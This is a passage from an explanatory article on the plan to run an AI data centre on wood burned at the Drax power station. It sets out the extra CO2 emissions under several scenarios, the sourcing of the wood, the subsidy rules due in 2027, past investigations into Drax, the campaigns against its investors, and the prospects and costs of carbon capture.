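Byline Times' *Keir Starmer's Government Allows UK's Biggest Polluter to Power AI* (2026) starts from a slightly higher baseline of 6.6 million tonnes, half of an older annual figure, and says the data centre would bring emissions back up to around 11 million. That increase is consistent with a 500 MW supply, but the article links it to plans for 1 GW, which would bring the total to more than 14 million.

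After March 2031 the baseline is much less certain, because nobody knows whether the station would stay open. The table shows four possibilities for a 1 GW data centre, using today's emissions from the grid and from gas.

| Without the Drax data centre | Extra CO2 a year from building it |
|---|---|
| The station closes, and nobody builds the data centre elsewhere | 8.0 million tonnes |
| The station closes, and the same data centre uses average grid power elsewhere | 6.9 million tonnes |
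| The station closes, and the same data centre runs on gas elsewhere | 4.5 million tonnes |
| The station would have sold the same power to the grid, and gas has to replace it | 3.5 million tonnes |

The last case is unlikely, since Drax could not cover its costs at normal market prices. The grid should also be cleaner by the 2030s, which would push the second case closer to 8 million. NRDC's use of "additional" is therefore reasonable if the station would otherwise close. Its estimate could be too low, because keeping the station open for a data centre would also let Drax burn wood for other customers on winter evenings.

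These totals leave out regrowth, which would reduce them over several decades if the forests recovered. They also leave out emissions from making and shipping the pellets, which would increase them.

Biofuelwatch reports that the Climate Change Committee, which advises the government on its climate targets, told ministers in 2025 not to give large biomass plants extended contracts to run "unabated at high load factors beyond 2027". (Unabated means without carbon capture.) The subsidy contract follows this advice by paying for only 27% of the station's capacity, but running a data centre on wood day and night would go against it. According to a guest article published by the think tank Green Alliance (2025), this would make the government's promise to end unabated biomass in 2031 "meaningless".

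### Where would the wood come from?

Drax imported more than 99% of its wood in 2025. According to Ember, 86.7% came from the United States and Canada, where Drax has 17 pellet mills, and 13.2% came from Europe, mainly Latvia. Drax used more than twenty times as much wood as Britain produces in pellets and briquettes each year, so it could not switch to British wood quickly.

Canada's share of the wood burned at Drax will probably shrink. Drax has closed its Williams Lake mill in British Columbia, as Majid reports, and in February 2026 the Guardian reported that the station would stop burning Canadian wood within a year. The station would then no longer use its most controversial source of wood, but it would depend even more on forests in the American South.

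Pellets are dried, so they weigh less than the fresh wood used to make them. Booth (2026) estimates in *Should EU citizens pay to prop up Drax* that the 7.6 million tonnes of pellets Drax burned in 2024 took about 14 million tonnes of freshly cut wood. At the same ratio, Phase 2 would need about 4 million tonnes of fresh wood a year, and a full gigawatt would need 8 or 9 million. Supplying a gigawatt would take around 70 shiploads of pellets a year, each as large as the biggest single delivery to Drax that NRDC recorded.

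The existing mills and ports have recently handled more than this, so the data centre would not necessarily push logging into new places. It would mainly keep up demand that is otherwise due to fall by more than half in 2027. Some trees would probably stay standing if that demand disappeared, but not all. Landowners in the American South earn most of their money from timber for building, and they might sell the smaller trees to a paper mill or to pellet buyers in Asia instead.

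Campaigners worry about which forests the wood comes from, as well as how much is used. Biofuelwatch says Drax's suppliers cut wood in a global biodiversity hotspot in the south-eastern United States, and that British sustainability rules do not protect those forests. Action Network says the project would "choke black communities" near the wood pellet mills. That is campaign language, but Mississippi's environmental regulator did fine a Drax mill $2.5m in 2020 for air pollution.

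### What changes in 2027?

From April 2027 Drax will have to follow tighter rules under the new subsidy contract. It described the main changes in its evidence to MPs:

- All of the wood must meet the government's land criteria for sustainability, up from at least 70% today.
- Drax may not use wood taken directly from primary or old-growth forest.
- Emissions from producing and transporting the fuel must be no more than 36.6 grams of CO2e per megajoule of electricity, or about 132 kilograms per MWh. A higher ceiling of 72.2 grams stays unchanged.
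- Auditors must give "reasonable assurance" about the supply chain, a stricter standard than the present "limited assurance", and Drax must report data for each pellet mill.

The Low Carbon Contracts Company will also be able to intervene when it finds a problem.

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. Drax says it has fully met the existing sustainability criteria for five years. Byline Times writes that supply-chain emissions must fall by about 36%, but Biofuelwatch says Drax is already below the new limit. If so, Drax would not need to cut them. At the limit, the supply chain for a gigawatt would add another 1.2 million tonnes of CO2e a year.

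The ban on old-growth wood could make more of a difference if officials can enforce it. Biofuelwatch points out that countries have no agreed definition of a primary forest and that official maps can be incomplete. It also objects that the government will still rely on private certification schemes, including one set up by the biomass industry.

It is less clear whether the rules would cover wood burned for the data centre. Byline Times says the plan "sidesteps sustainability standards entirely". An energy department spokesperson told the newspaper that Drax must use only sustainable biomass, "with not a penny of subsidy paid for anything less". That could mean only that Drax would lose subsidy for breaking the rules. If so, the penalty would not affect the data centre's power, which would receive no subsidy.

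"Entirely" still seems too strong for the years before 2031. Ministers have to consider sustainability before they consent to a direct supply, and they could apply the same standards to all the wood on the site. That would also be easier to check, since pellets for the grid and the data centre would arrive on the same ships. But the contract and its rules end in March 2031, so they would not cover Phase 3 and would cover at most the first few years of Phase 2. Biofuelwatch's *Drax report 2026* (2026) adds that even the new contract does not limit the total amount of wood the station can burn.

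### What have investigators found?

Drax's sourcing has drawn repeated investigations, mostly about wood from Canada.

| Date | Who | Finding or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | BBC Panorama | Reported that Drax was cutting primary forest in British Columbia |
| 2024 | Ofgem | Found that Drax had submitted inaccurate data on its pellets; Drax agreed to pay £25m |
| April 2025 | Public Accounts Committee of MPs | Warned that biomass companies risked "marking their own homework" |
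| November 2025 | Stand.earth, a campaign group | Said Drax was still taking old-growth wood, including trees 250 years old |
| June 2026 | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator | Closed its investigation without action |

Ofgem's case produced the firmest finding against Drax, although it concerned the quality of the company's data. Ofgem found no evidence that Drax had deliberately misreported or had received subsidies it was not entitled to. The MPs went further, concluding that neither the energy department nor Ofgem clearly knew how well generators were meeting the rules. If they are right, the absence of a proven breach is weaker evidence that Drax met those rules.

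The FCA examined what Drax had told investors about its wood between January 2022 and March 2024, and whether three annual reports followed stock market rules. Drax said in *Closure of Investigation by the FCA* that the regulator had "no concerns warranting further investigation". This removes a worry for Brookfield and Qai, but the FCA was checking statements to shareholders and did not certify that the forests were sustainable. Its decision also does not address Stand.earth's later claims about 2024 and 2025.

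### The campaign against the investors

Before Drax named its partners, the campaign group Biofuelwatch warned in its *Open Letter to Data Centre Operators and Investors* that logging for biomass creates a "carbon debt", quoting a 2021 letter from 500 scientists. According to Biofuelwatch's press release, the groups that signed the open letter came from Britain and from countries that supply the wood, including the United States, Canada, Portugal and Brazil.

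After November's announcement, the Stop Burning Trees Coalition began naming Brookfield, Radiant and Qai in its campaign. Its letter page repeats accusations against Brookfield of deforestation and human rights violations in four countries, and contrasts them with the company's stated aim of reducing its effect on the environment. The coalition also claims some credit for the failure of the growth zone bid. Environmental concerns were only one of the reported reasons for the refusal, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign mattered.

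Some MPs share the objections. The Conservative Sir Roger Gale told Byline Times he did not oppose Drax moving into AI if the power was "genuinely clean", but called its current claims "sleight of hand". Labour's Alex Sobel called running data centres on Drax's wood "ludicrous". Pippa Heylings, a Liberal Democrat, worried that it would lock in demand for pellets for years.

Drax did not respond to Byline Times before publication. Its general answer, which it gave MPs, is that wood is renewable because growing trees absorb CO2, and that its fuel meets British law and the company's own sourcing policy. Brookfield, Radiant and Qai do not appear to have answered the coalition publicly. They may see no need to while their investment decisions are some way off, but a tenant with a climate target would probably ask them the same questions.

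### Would carbon capture solve the problem?

For years Drax answered its critics by pointing to BECCS, its plan to capture carbon at the station. The gas from the boilers would pass through a tower where a liquid solvent absorbed the CO2. Heating the solvent would release the CO2, and a pipeline would carry it to storage in rock under the North Sea. The heat would come from steam that could otherwise drive the turbines, so a unit with capture equipment would produce noticeably less electricity.

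Supporters call the process carbon negative because trees take CO2 from the air and the power station then puts it underground. Booth objects that burying carbon from a felled tree removes nothing new from the atmosphere, since the tree was already storing it. This is true when the wood burns, because the carbon has only moved from the forest to underground storage, with some escaping on the way. If the forest grows back, the new trees absorb more CO2 while the old carbon stays underground. The process can therefore become carbon negative, but only after years of regrowth, and only if the forest would have absorbed less CO2 without the logging.

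Under the growth zone bid, equipment from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries would capture at least 8 million tonnes of CO2 a year, according to ServerNews. That was plausible for a station running as much as Drax did in 2025, but at the level the new subsidy supports, the station would produce only about 5.8 million tonnes in total. To capture 8 million, Drax would need to run its boilers far more than the subsidy supports, which a large data centre would help it to do.

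Drax first proposed BECCS in 2019 and aimed to be carbon negative by 2030, which it now has no realistic prospect of achieving. Gardiner said in December 2025 that the project needed government support and a regional network to transport and store the CO2. Byline Times reports that in its next annual report, Drax effectively ended further investment in BECCS in favour of batteries and the data centre. Ember also mentions the reported closure of a capture trial.

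Cost is a large obstacle. Ember estimates that BECCS at Drax would need around £30bn in new subsidies. The government has set aside up to £21.7bn over 25 years for carbon capture as a whole, and says it has made no final decision on large BECCS projects.

European carbon trading might provide some of the money. Booth calculates that Drax could earn about €1.2bn a year if the EU and UK linked their schemes and the EU went ahead with a proposal to buy permanent carbon removals. At her price of €86 a tonne, that would require capturing all 14 million tonnes the station emitted in 2025. Capturing the 8 million tonnes in the growth zone bid would earn about €690m. Drax might not qualify, however, because the proposal covers removals within the EU.

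In the November 2026 plan, Drax did not list carbon capture among its conditions for Phase 1, which would use grid power anyway, and it has not made capture a condition of the later phases. Ministers could require capture in return for consenting to a direct supply before 2031, but that would probably stop Phase 2 because there is no pipeline or funding. Under the plans published so far, Phases 2 and 3 would release all of their CO2 into the air.
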